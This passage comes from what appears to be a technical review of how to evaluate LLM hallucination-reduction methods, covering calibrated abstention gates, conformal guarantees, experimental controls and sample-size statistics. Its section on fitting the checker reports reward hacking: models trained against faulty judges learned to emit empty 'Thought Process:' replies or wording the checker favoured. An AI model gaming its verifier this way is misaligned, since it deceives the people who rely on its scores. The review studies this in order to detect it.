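Solving this with the binomial distribution gives u ≈ 5.2%. A developer who has promised an error rate of at most 5% therefore can't yet claim with 95% confidence to have kept that promise, even though the observed rate is 3%. Even with no errors in 300 answers, the bound would be 1%.

The sample size here is the number of released answers. If the gate releases 30% of drafts, the developer needs about 1,000 test questions to get a sample of 300. The bound also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for errors that the judge missed.

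### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The 5.2% figure holds only if the developer chose the threshold before seeing the test results, but developers often search for one. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that computes an upper bound on the error rate and picks the largest threshold that meets the target.

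Testing more thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates slightly above the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds release mostly the same answers, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% equally among the 20 tests, leaving 0.25% for each. The upper bound for 9 errors in 300 then rises from 5.2% to 6.9%. Alternatively, the developer can choose the threshold on one set of questions and test only that threshold on another set. This avoids the correction but requires more labelled answers.

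Some calibration rules need no correction when the error can only rise as the gate becomes more permissive. The error rate among accepted answers can also fall, because accepting one more correct answer lowers it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule called LEC. For a target of 20%, LEC keeps the most permissive threshold at which the number of errors plus one is at most 20% of the number of accepted answers. With 25 calibration cases from the paper's example distribution, the true error rate is 20.8%.

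That is a small miss, and the paper's own method for preventing it has a substantial drawback. The method first certifies a cautious threshold on separate data, with a correction for the 20 candidates, and then relaxes it by a limited amount. These are the results on TriviaQA with a target of 20%.

| Model | LEC: answer rate | LEC: error rate among answered | Certified: answer rate | Certified: error rate among answered |
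|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.8% | 20.2% | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.0% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 9.1% |

LEC's error rates are within about a quarter of a percentage point of the target, but they combine 100 random splits of the data, and single splits may have missed by more. The certified gate keeps its error rate far below the target but withholds between 39% and 99% of the answers that LEC would have released. An older method, Learn then Test, released more answers than the certified gate in 51 of 60 comparisons. Its guarantee is also more useful for deploying a single gate, because it applies to the chosen threshold rather than to an average over possible calibration sets.

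### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods set a threshold by ranking a new case among calibration cases. They need no assumptions about how the score works, but they assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the new case could just as well have been any of the calibration cases.

Conformal factuality applies this to long answers by deleting doubtful claims. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure:

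1. Split each calibration answer into claims, score every claim for support and label it true or false.
2. For each answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is true. If the highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.6, the threshold is 0.6.
3. Rank these thresholds and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of calibration answers and α is the permitted failure rate.
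4. In a new answer, keep only the claims that score above the chosen threshold.

With 99 calibration answers and α = 0.1, the developer takes the 90th lowest threshold. The new answer's threshold is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the chosen threshold, and if so, the filter removes every false claim.

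The guarantee is that at least 90% of answers contain no false claim after filtering, which is stricter than having 90% of claims true. But an answer with no claims left counts as a success. If the filter empties 40 of 100 answers, the guarantee still allows 10 of the other 60 to contain a false claim, or 17% of the answers a user could read. Chen and colleagues found that filtering at high factuality levels often left empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and how many still contain enough to answer the question.

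Conformal abstention withholds the whole draft. Hammar and colleagues prove a version in which the threshold is calibrated only on hallucinated actions and blocks all but a chosen share of them. If that share is 10%, at most 10% of hallucinated drafts pass on average. This limit does not apply to the error rate among released answers, which also depends on how many correct drafts pass. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts are wrong and 4 of them pass. If 36 correct drafts also pass, 10% of the released answers are wrong, but if only 12 correct drafts pass, 25% are wrong.

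Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. The proof covers one new case from the same distribution as the calibration cases, but the full system collects feedback and tries again until a proposal passes. If three proposals are all hallucinated and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 27%.

Most conformal guarantees cover the average error rate across both calibration sets and new questions. A 10% guarantee can hold even if half of all calibration sets produce a gate with a 5% error rate and the other half produce one with 15%. A developer usually has only one calibration set, so they could get the 15% gate. A high-probability guarantee addresses this by setting a minimum chance, such as 95%, that the chosen gate meets the target.

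The error rate is also averaged over all released answers, so some groups of answers can have a much higher rate. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments on common-sense questions, relaxing the certified threshold released about 10 more answers per 100 questions. About 23% of these additional answers were wrong, although the target was 20%. The gate still met its target overall because the answers released under the stricter threshold were much more accurate.

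### When the questions change

A shift in the mix of questions can break a guarantee even if the gate works exactly as before. Suppose the 300 released answers in the earlier test were 80% easy questions, with a 1% error rate, and 20% hard ones, with an 11% error rate. The overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%

If users later ask harder questions and the proportions among released answers reverse, the overall error rate becomes 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%. That is well above the 5.2% bound, although the error rate within each group hasn't changed.

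Chen and colleagues confirmed that conformal factuality fails under such shifts, and also when they added distractor claims to the answers. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that even when the questions stay the same, changing the sampling temperature or storing the model's weights at lower precision can break the match between calibration and use. Its tests covered eight small models and four datasets. A developer who compresses a model should therefore recalibrate its gate.

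In *RAGScope*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a fast gate for document-based answers works on new material. The gate combines signals such as the share of the answer's words missing from the document, whether the answer's numbers match those in the document, and the length of its longest supported passage. It takes about 6 milliseconds per answer on an ordinary processor, compared with 146 and 223 for two model-based checkers.

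Their first concern was leakage, where information from the test data gets into training. RAGTruth, their main dataset, has six answers for each source text. If these were split between the training and test sets, the gate could learn which texts tend to produce errors. Liu and colleagues therefore kept all six in the same set and calculated word statistics from the training texts only. The table shows what remained unfaithful to the documents when the gate accepted the lowest-risk half of the answers.

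| Task | Unfaithful, all answers | Unfaithful, accepted half |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Turning data into text | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| All three together | 34.9% | 14.1% |

The combined gate in the last row leaves 14.1% of accepted answers unfaithful, whereas accepting half of the answers in each task would leave an average of 24.6%. The combined rate is lower probably because the gate rejects most of the data-to-text answers, so a company that only turned data into text would have a much higher rate.

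The gate works better for choosing which answers to check. Among the riskiest 10% of answers, 75% were unfaithful, more than twice the overall rate, but this group contained only about a fifth of all unfaithful answers. ROUGE-L, a standard word-overlap measure, did nearly as well, with 74%.

Liu and colleagues also trained a simpler version of the gate on a second dataset, HaluBench, and it reached an AUC of 0.879 on a random split of all six sources. When they trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, the average AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than chance. For answers from RAGTruth it was 0.218, so the gate mostly rated faithful answers as riskier than unfaithful ones.

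Part of the fall comes from averaging over sources instead of pooling them. The share of missing words, which needs no training, also drops from 0.761 to 0.644 with that change. But it stays clearly above chance and the trained gate doesn't, so the gate had evidently learned patterns specific to the sources it saw.

Training a gate on labelled answers from the new source recovers much of the lost performance. With 50 labelled answers, the gate reached an average AUC of 0.665, and with 200 it reached 0.685. With 25, it was no better than the untrained score. The untrained score is therefore the safer choice when there are no labels from the new source.

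### Certifying one question at a time

An average over questions is little comfort to someone who has asked a hard one. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to give a guarantee for each question separately. The system samples answers to the same question, and a verifier marks each as valid or invalid. After n samples, the bounds on the question's true error rate are

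observed error rate ± √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong verdict. The formula allows for checking the result after every sample. If the upper bound falls below the permitted error rate, the system releases the next answer it generates. If the lower bound rises above that rate, or the samples run out, it abstains.

Mohandas tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with a permitted error rate of 40%, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 samples. The system certified all of the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events.

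The reported sample counts don't fit the formula. Even with no invalid answers, the upper bound first falls below 40% at the 17th sample, but the easy questions averaged 9.3 samples. Rejecting a question takes at least 7 samples, even if every answer is invalid, but the hard questions averaged 6.1. The experiment must have used a different bound or different settings, so its results are weak evidence for the method as described.

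The method would also need too many samples to be practical at a useful error rate. For a limit of 5%, the same formula requires more than 1,200 valid answers in a row to a single question. The method also needs a verifier that can judge every sample. With such a verifier, it would be simpler to release an answer that has already passed than to generate a new, unchecked one.

### When the model and gate keep changing

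When developers update a model, its past test results come from versions no longer in use, and its new training data may depend on what those versions answered. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, address this by giving more weight to past cases that the new system is likely to produce. At each update, their method estimates the error rate for every candidate setting of the gate and adds a margin large enough to cover the worst underestimate among them. It then picks a setting whose total is below the target. If none qualifies, it uses a fallback already known to be safe, which for a question-answering system could mean abstaining on every question.

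The margin corrects for searching over many settings, and the guarantee holds with high probability. But it is exact only in the limit as the amount of data grows, and it assumes the mix of questions stays the same. It therefore covers changes in the system but not users who start asking harder questions.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions. They required an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with a 20% chance of missing that target allowed. They started with 512 labelled cases and added 128 in each round. Over 200 simulated histories, the method met this requirement and had lower error rates than the alternatives they compared.

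The sequence of models in that test was fixed in advance, so the gate's decisions had no effect on later training. A second language-model test, which filtered claims from medical answers, involved no updates. Only the experiments on breast cancer diagnosis and stock picking had a feedback loop, and neither used a language model. The 20% allowance also applies to each round separately. If the rounds were independent and each used the full allowance, the system would have an 89% chance of exceeding its 10% target at least once in ten rounds.

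## Controls that show whether the feedback did the work

A new method may halve the hallucination rate for reasons other than its feedback about truth. The system might answer less often, use more computation or follow an instruction that came with the feedback. Researchers can test each explanation with a control, a comparison system that shares that feature but lacks the feedback.

### Silence at the same answer rate

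Binary RAR's results on PopQA show how to distinguish better decisions from simply answering fewer questions. Before training, Qwen3-8B got 71.2% of all questions wrong. It got 22.3% of its attempts right, so it must have attempted about 91.6% of the questions (71.2/0.777). After training, it attempted 44.8% and got 40.2% of those right.

If the untrained model had skipped questions at random until it also attempted 44.8%, it would have kept 48.9% (44.8/91.6) of both its correct and its incorrect answers.

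| Version | Answer rate | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 91.6% | 20.4% | 71.2% |
| Untrained, random silence | 44.8% | 10.0% | 34.8% |
| Binary RAR | 44.8% | 18.0% | 26.8% |
| Untrained, perfect silence | 44.8% | 20.4% | 24.4% |

The second and fourth rows are calculated from figures in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rather than measured in experiments. Declining questions at random would account for about 36 points of the 44-point drop in wrong answers. The remaining 8 points must come almost entirely from the model getting better at choosing which questions to answer, because its accuracy when forced to guess barely changed (20.2% before training and 20.6% after).

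Binary RAR's 8-point gain is much smaller than the headline figure, but perfect abstention at the same answer rate would have gained only about 10 points. Binary RAR therefore achieved roughly three-quarters of the possible improvement.

Abstaining at random is also an easy control to beat. A harder one is to let the untrained model answer only when an uncertainty score passes a threshold, set to match the trained model's answer rate. Using semantic entropy as the score, Zhang and colleagues had untrained Qwen3-8B answer 41.2% of PopQA questions, and 51.6% of those answers were wrong. Binary RAR answered slightly more often, and 59.8% of its answers were wrong. The two studies may have used different prompts and different parts of PopQA, so this doesn't show that the gate is better, but it is a good reason to test both on the same questions.

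Zhang and colleagues also derive a formula that separates better answers from better abstentions:

error rate among answered = e/c − g − d × (1 − c)/c

Here e is the share of questions the original model gets wrong when it answers everything, and c is the new answer rate. g is the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right answers it makes wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. d is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong.

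Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it withholds 50 answers, 42 of which would have been wrong, and makes a net 4 corrections among the rest. That leaves 60 − 42 − 4 = 14 errors in the 50 answers it gives, or 28%. The formula also gives 1.2 − 0.08 − 0.84 = 0.28.

Across nine combinations of model and question set, TruthRL's d averaged 84.3%. A semantic-entropy gate on the untrained models reached 84.6% at the same answer rates, while a gate based on average word probability reached only 59.5%. TruthRL also made about 5 net corrections per 100 answers, which a gate can't make. Its advantage over a strong gate therefore came from better answers, although its reward was designed to teach abstention.

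The same calculation helps when comparing two existing models. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity they were asked about 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of entities and Gemma on 58.7%. If Gemma had abstained at random as often as Llama did, its hallucination rate would have been about 41%. Llama's more frequent abstention therefore accounts for about 17 of the 29 points between them, and the rest reflects its better choice of when to answer.

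### Extra computation

Two rounds of self-review in Huang and colleagues' setup take five model calls, so the fair comparison is a vote among five independent answers. This method is called self-consistency, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a search over several lines of reasoning.

Voting can help even though it adds no feedback. If a model gets a yes/no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that most of five answers are right is

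10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 68%

On questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, a revision loop that raised accuracy to 66% would look useful, but a majority vote over five answers would beat it with the same number of calls. On questions that the model gets right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 32%, so the comparison needs a realistic mix of questions. If the loop can abstain, the voting control should be able to as well, for instance by answering only when at least four of the five answers agree.

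Counting calls can still be unfair, because a call that includes a draft and several critiques uses more input tokens than one that includes only the question. Total tokens or total cost is a better measure. Long answers also need a different kind of vote, such as keeping only the claims that appear in most drafts.

If the feedback loop uses web search, the control needs the same search results. CRITIC tested revision without search, which shows how much the search results add. Researchers can measure the effect of the revision itself by comparing the full loop with a control that puts the search results in the prompt for the first draft and skips the revision.

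For a training method, the equivalent control is a model trained on the same questions for just as long, but with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Wei and colleagues included this control for TruthRL.

### Sham feedback

Sham feedback has the form of real feedback but none of its information, like a placebo in a drug trial. With GRPO, a researcher can create it by shuffling the verifier's scores among the answers to each question. The mean and standard deviation of each group stay the same, so the advantages are as large as before, but they no longer depend on whether an answer is true.

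Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including sham ones, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The model's accuracy before training was 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer the model had often given | 24.1 points |
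| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29 points, but that was only about 8 points more than in the coin-flip run, so only those 8 can clearly be attributed to correctness. The effect of sham rewards depended heavily on the model and the test. They mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, they changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

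Coin-flip rewards favour no answer on average, so the gains need another explanation. Shao and colleagues attribute them to GRPO's clipping. If clipping lets a word's probability rise by at most a fifth in one update, a word at 50% can rise to 60%, but a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random updates may therefore strengthen the model's existing habits. One such habit was writing Python code as a way of reasoning, without running it. Before training, 65% of answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training, over 90% of answers contained code.

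This habit can't explain all of the gain from the coin flip. If the model had used code in every answer and the accuracy of those answers had stayed the same, its overall accuracy would have been 60.9%. That is a gain of 11.5 points, about half of what the coin flip produced.

Others dispute the clipping explanation or add to it:

- Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame test questions in the training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains.
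- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that sham rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.
- Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance flat with simpler training algorithms, whereas GRPO could move it considerably in either direction.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter and report gains on Llama and QwQ models too. They argue that a strong model produces fewer wrong answers for the coin flip to reward.

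Contamination is a good explanation for much of the MATH-500 result, but more recent experiments show that it is incomplete. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that random rewards could improve OLMo-2 on synthetic problems. When they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

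The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs. In a related experiment, one of 16 runs took a model from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A sham control therefore needs several runs, since one lucky run could make useful feedback look worthless and one unlucky run could hide the fact that the feedback didn't help.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and consider the cause of these gains unresolved. They recommend running both random-reward and format-reward controls on more than one model family. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

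These maths results don't show that hallucination training works the same way. A random reward can't teach a model someone's birthday, but it could strengthen an existing habit, such as hedging. Binary RAR's main comparison has no random reward, but it does include a run that used the same algorithm with a judge model's quality rating as the reward. That run lowered wrong answers on PopQA only to 68.8%. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain Binary RAR's much larger effect, but a shuffled reward would test this more directly.

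In a revision loop, the sham feedback can be a comment written about a different draft, or a generic request to check the answer. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-7B was given misleading reward messages in its prompt. These helped less than real ones, but the model still did better than the plain baseline. The suggested reason is that telling a model it is wrong makes it reconsider hard questions, even if the message has nothing to do with what the model wrote. Someone who compared the loop only with a single draft would attribute this effect to the content of the feedback.

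A gate needs no separate sham. Shuffling its risk scores makes it withhold answers at random, which is the control already used for silence.

### The prompt-only baseline

Many methods include an instruction to abstain, and this instruction may account for most of the reduction in hallucination. The control for this is to give the original model a plain request to say when it is unsure. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* includes this control. Its untrained model received the same instruction as the trained one and still tried to answer over 90% of PopQA questions. A stricter control would try several wordings, choose the best on separate questions, and state the penalty for a wrong answer in the prompt.

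*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests a system that combines an instruction to abstain with a gate. The system hallucinated on 0% to 4% of test items across three models. But the instruction alone reached 0% on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, so the gate could not lower the rate further. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, adding the gate lowered the rate from 6% to 4%.

Prompt wording can also change accuracy without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. This seems to mean percentage points, in which case the prompt helped nearly as much as training with coin-flip rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training was adaptation to the template.

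Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in seven popular reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with published scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported much lower baselines, and some trained models did worse than the original model in a standard evaluation. This is a serious criticism, but the scores came from different setups, and a better setup might raise the trained model's score too. Researchers can avoid the dispute by testing the original and trained models each with the prompt and settings that suit it best.

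### Bundled parts

Papers often test a system with several parts by removing one part at a time. This works when each part contributes something different, but can fail when two parts do the same job. Suppose an instruction and a gate could each eliminate nearly all hallucinations on its own. Removing either one would change almost nothing, so both would look useless.

When a method has two parts, researchers should test four versions: neither part, each part alone, and both together. Prasad and colleagues did this for RLFR by testing the original and trained models, each with and without inserted corrections. Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so a practical compromise is to test each part alone and the full system without that part.

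### Brevity

For long answers, the equivalent of abstaining at random is deleting claims at random. In the Binary RAR biographies, cutting the original model's answers this way to the length of the trained model's would have left about 4.0 correct claims and 9.6 wrong ones. The trained model wrote 8.6 correct and 5.0 wrong, so it did far more than shorten its answers.

Random deletion is probably too weak a control here as well, because a model asked for a short biography may choose the best-known facts, which it is more likely to get right. A better control would be to ask the original model for an answer of the same length. For training, a useful control would be a sham reward that passes each answer with probability 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of claims in the answer. Like Binary RAR, this reward favours short answers, but it doesn't depend on whether the claims are true.

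The model can also replace important facts with trivial ones while keeping the number of correct claims the same. Measuring content coverage with a checklist, as Wang and colleagues did in their rubric study, can detect this.

### Fitting the checker

A model may raise its score by learning what its verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an extreme case in which a model trained against a faulty judge replied with only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. In a subtler case, a model trained against a checker of reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers. The checker had evidently rewarded the wording as well as the reasoning.

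The first remedy is to grade the results with a judge that wasn't used in training. The Binary RAR evaluation used OpenAI models instead of the training verifier to check long answers, and Zhang and colleagues also used different models for training and testing. As a second test, a separate model can rewrite both systems' answers in the same plain style, without changing their claims, before the judge grades them.

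Several automatic judges provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. In another, training against reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. Blind human labels are therefore still necessary.

### Narrow learning

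Training may teach a model about a particular set of questions or damage skills that the test doesn't measure. The model trained with Binary RAR averaged 62.2 across ten general benchmarks, compared with 61.6 before training. A stricter test would use benchmarks that the researchers hadn't monitored during training.

Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual questions. Gupta and Joshi describe models whose accuracy stayed flat or rose after training on their own majority answers. Yet across three models, they had lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only 0.7% more. Reporting gains and losses for each question would reveal these losses.

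Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small models to say "I'm not sure" when the average probability of the words in their original answer was low. They compared this with training on labels that identified wrong answers. The comparison controlled for several problems, because the development and test questions shared no entities, the answer rates were approximately equal, and the judge came from a third model family. The two methods' error rates did not differ detectably on any model.

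The control for memorization is less convincing. In it, models trained harder on the low-confidence questions instead of learning to abstain, and hallucination didn't fall. But the test questions were about different entities, so memorizing the training answers could hardly have helped. A control is informative only if it could plausibly have matched the method. A more useful one would have used the same word-probability score to decide when to withhold the untrained model's answers, which would show whether the training added anything.

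A trained gate should also be compared with a simple score. Liu and colleagues' gate, which failed on new sources, barely beat ROUGE-L even on their main dataset. The AUCs were 0.798 and 0.792, a difference within chance variation. On data-to-text answers, ROUGE-L was clearly better, with 0.713 against 0.663.

### Which methods need which controls

Training methods need the widest set of controls because they change every later answer. Revision loops don't change the weights, so they can't damage the model's other skills, but they need an equal-computation baseline and sham comments. A gate mainly needs to be compared with withholding answers at random and with a simple score, both at the same answer rate. If it samples several answers to compute its score, it also needs to beat a vote over those answers.

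| Rival explanation | Control | What would count against the method | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Random silence and a simple gate at the same answer rate | The control gives as many correct answers | Any method that can abstain |
| Extra computation | Voting with the same number of tokens, or equally long training with a plain reward | The control does as well | Training, loops and gates that sample answers |
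| Presence of feedback | Shuffled scores or comments on another draft | The sham produces most of the gain | Training and loops |
| Instructions | The original model with a request to say if unsure | The prompt alone does as well | All three |
| Bundled parts | Each part alone, and the full system without it | One simple part produces the whole gain | Any method with several parts |
| Brevity | Correct claims, content coverage and a request for a shorter answer | Useful content falls, or the short answer is as accurate | Training, loops and gates that delete claims |
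| Fitting the checker | A different judge and blind human labels | The gain shrinks sharply | Training, loops and gates trained on a judge's labels |
| Narrow learning | New subjects, plus unmonitored skill tests for training | The gain disappears or other skills decline | Training and trained gates; new subjects only for loops |

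## How large the effect is and how many questions it takes to see it

A method can beat every control and still help too little to matter. A test with few questions may also show a large gain by chance. Suppose a model gives false answers to 20% of questions, and a new method lowers this to 15%.

### Points, percentages and correct answers lost

When the rate of false answers falls from 20% to 15%, the absolute change is 5 percentage points, or one fewer false answer in every 20 questions. The relative change is 25%. A paper could correctly report "5 points" in its results table and "25% fewer hallucinations" in its abstract. A fall from 0.4% to 0.3% is also a 25% cut, but it prevents only one false answer in every 1,000 questions.

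Neither number accounts for the correct answers that a method suppresses. Dividing the fall in wrong answers by the fall in correct answers gives the number of wrong answers avoided per correct answer lost. The table lists this ratio for results from earlier sections. The last column shows the ratio expected from withholding answers at random, which equals the original ratio of wrong to correct answers.

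| Comparison | Fewer wrong | Fewer correct | Avoided per correct answer lost | Random silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL against a right-or-wrong reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.1 points | 3.7 points | 5.4 | 0.7 |
| Two-answer gate on GPT-5, SimpleQA | about 30 points | 7 points | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Abstention reward of +0.3, Qwen3 4B | 17.0 points | 17.4 points | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Abstention reward of 0, Qwen3 4B | 0.3 points | 9.7 points | 0.03 | 0.4 |

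The ratio is unstable when a method loses few correct answers, since losing one instead of two doubles it. It has no useful meaning if correct answers increase, as they did with TruthRL relative to the untrained Llama. In that case, reporting the two changes separately is better.

### Separate questions for each system

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes 80% as the usual minimum. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none.

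If the two systems answer separate random sets of questions, the number each one needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square bracket measures how much single answers vary. For a fall from 20% to 15%,

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 900 questions per system

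Halving the effect means about four times as many questions are needed to detect it. Detecting a fall from 20% to 17.5% would take about 3,800 questions per system. An imperfect judge shrinks the observed difference, so even more questions are needed.

### The same questions for both systems

Researchers can usually give both systems the same questions, so neither gets an easier set by chance. For example, the new method might remove a false answer on 8% of the questions and introduce one on 3%, with abstentions counted as not false.

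| | New system: false | New system: not false |
|---|---|---|
| Old system: false | 12% | 8% |
| Old system: not false | 3% | 77% |

The old system's error rate is 12 + 8 = 20%, and the new one's is 12 + 3 = 15%. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which the systems differ. If the method made no difference, each of those questions would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin flip. With F fixes and B breaks, the test statistic is

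(F − B)² / (F + B)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In a test of 340 questions, one would expect about 27 fixes and 10 breaks, which gives 17²/37 ≈ 7.8. F and B have to be counts. Putting in the shares, 0.08 and 0.03, gives 0.02 however many questions there are.

The coin-flip reasoning also applies to published results. GPT-4o got two fewer of 244 medical questions right after reviewing its answers. If only those two answers changed between right and wrong, both would change in the same direction half the time by chance, so the result is no evidence of harm.

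Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the sample-size formula for this design. If f and b are the shares of questions fixed and broken,

n = 7.85 × [f + b − (f − b)²] / (f − b)²

If 8% of answers change in one direction and 3% in the other, the comparison needs 7.85 × 0.1075 / 0.0025 ≈ 340 questions, compared with 900 per system when each system answers a separate set. The size of this reduction depends on the total number of answers that change, counting both directions. The net fall is 5 points in every row below.

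| Fixed | Broken | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | about 150 |
| 8% | 3% | about 340 |
| 13% | 8% | about 650 |

A gate belongs in the top row because it can remove false answers but cannot add any. But a gate that withheld answers at random would also pass this test with enough questions. The sample size should therefore be based on the comparison with a control that answers the same share of questions, where the difference is smaller.

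Kotawala compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by a factor of about 2.15. The paper credits the unpaired formula to Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but Miller's formula is paired and also works for graded scores. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

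A researcher planning a test has to guess f and b beforehand, and development questions are a good basis for the guess. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the rate at which two models agreed on the development set and the rate at which they agreed on the test set.

Some fixes and breaks are noise, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Lowering it much further requires more questions.

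### What a pilot of 100 questions can show

Suppose a pilot gives each system 100 separate questions, and the number of false answers falls from 20 to 12. That is an 8-point fall, or 40% in relative terms. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between such pilots, is

√(0.20 × 0.80/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100) ≈ 5.2 points

The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 5.2, which runs from an increase in false answers of about 2 points to a decrease of about 18, enough to nearly eliminate them. A pilot of this size would detect a true fall from 20% to 15% only about 15% of the time. It has 80% power only for a fall to about 7%. Statistically significant results from such small tests tend to exaggerate the effect.

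If both systems had answered the same 100 questions, the conclusion would depend on the number of fixes and breaks. With 10 fixes and 2 breaks, the interval is from about 1 to 15 points better. With 14 fixes and 6 breaks, it is from 1 point worse to 17 points better. The totals are 20 and 12 in both cases, so readers can't run the test if a paper reports only the totals.

Those two paired intervals use a method by Bonett and Price, which adds 1 to the fixes, 1 to the breaks and 2 to the number of questions before the usual calculation. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends this method, based on simulations, for tests of 15 to 100 questions. For the same range, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test and warns against bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test questions, because they are usually too narrow.

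Miller's guide relies on the normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that this approximation fails on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is small, but the approximation can give absurd results with very few questions. If a model makes no errors in 20 questions, the normal interval for its error rate is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, is 0% to 16%. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, so their position is compatible with Miller's.

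### Claims in one answer stand or fall together

The formulas above assume that every question adds independent information, but claims within a long answer are not independent of each other. For example, a model that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and publications all wrong.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

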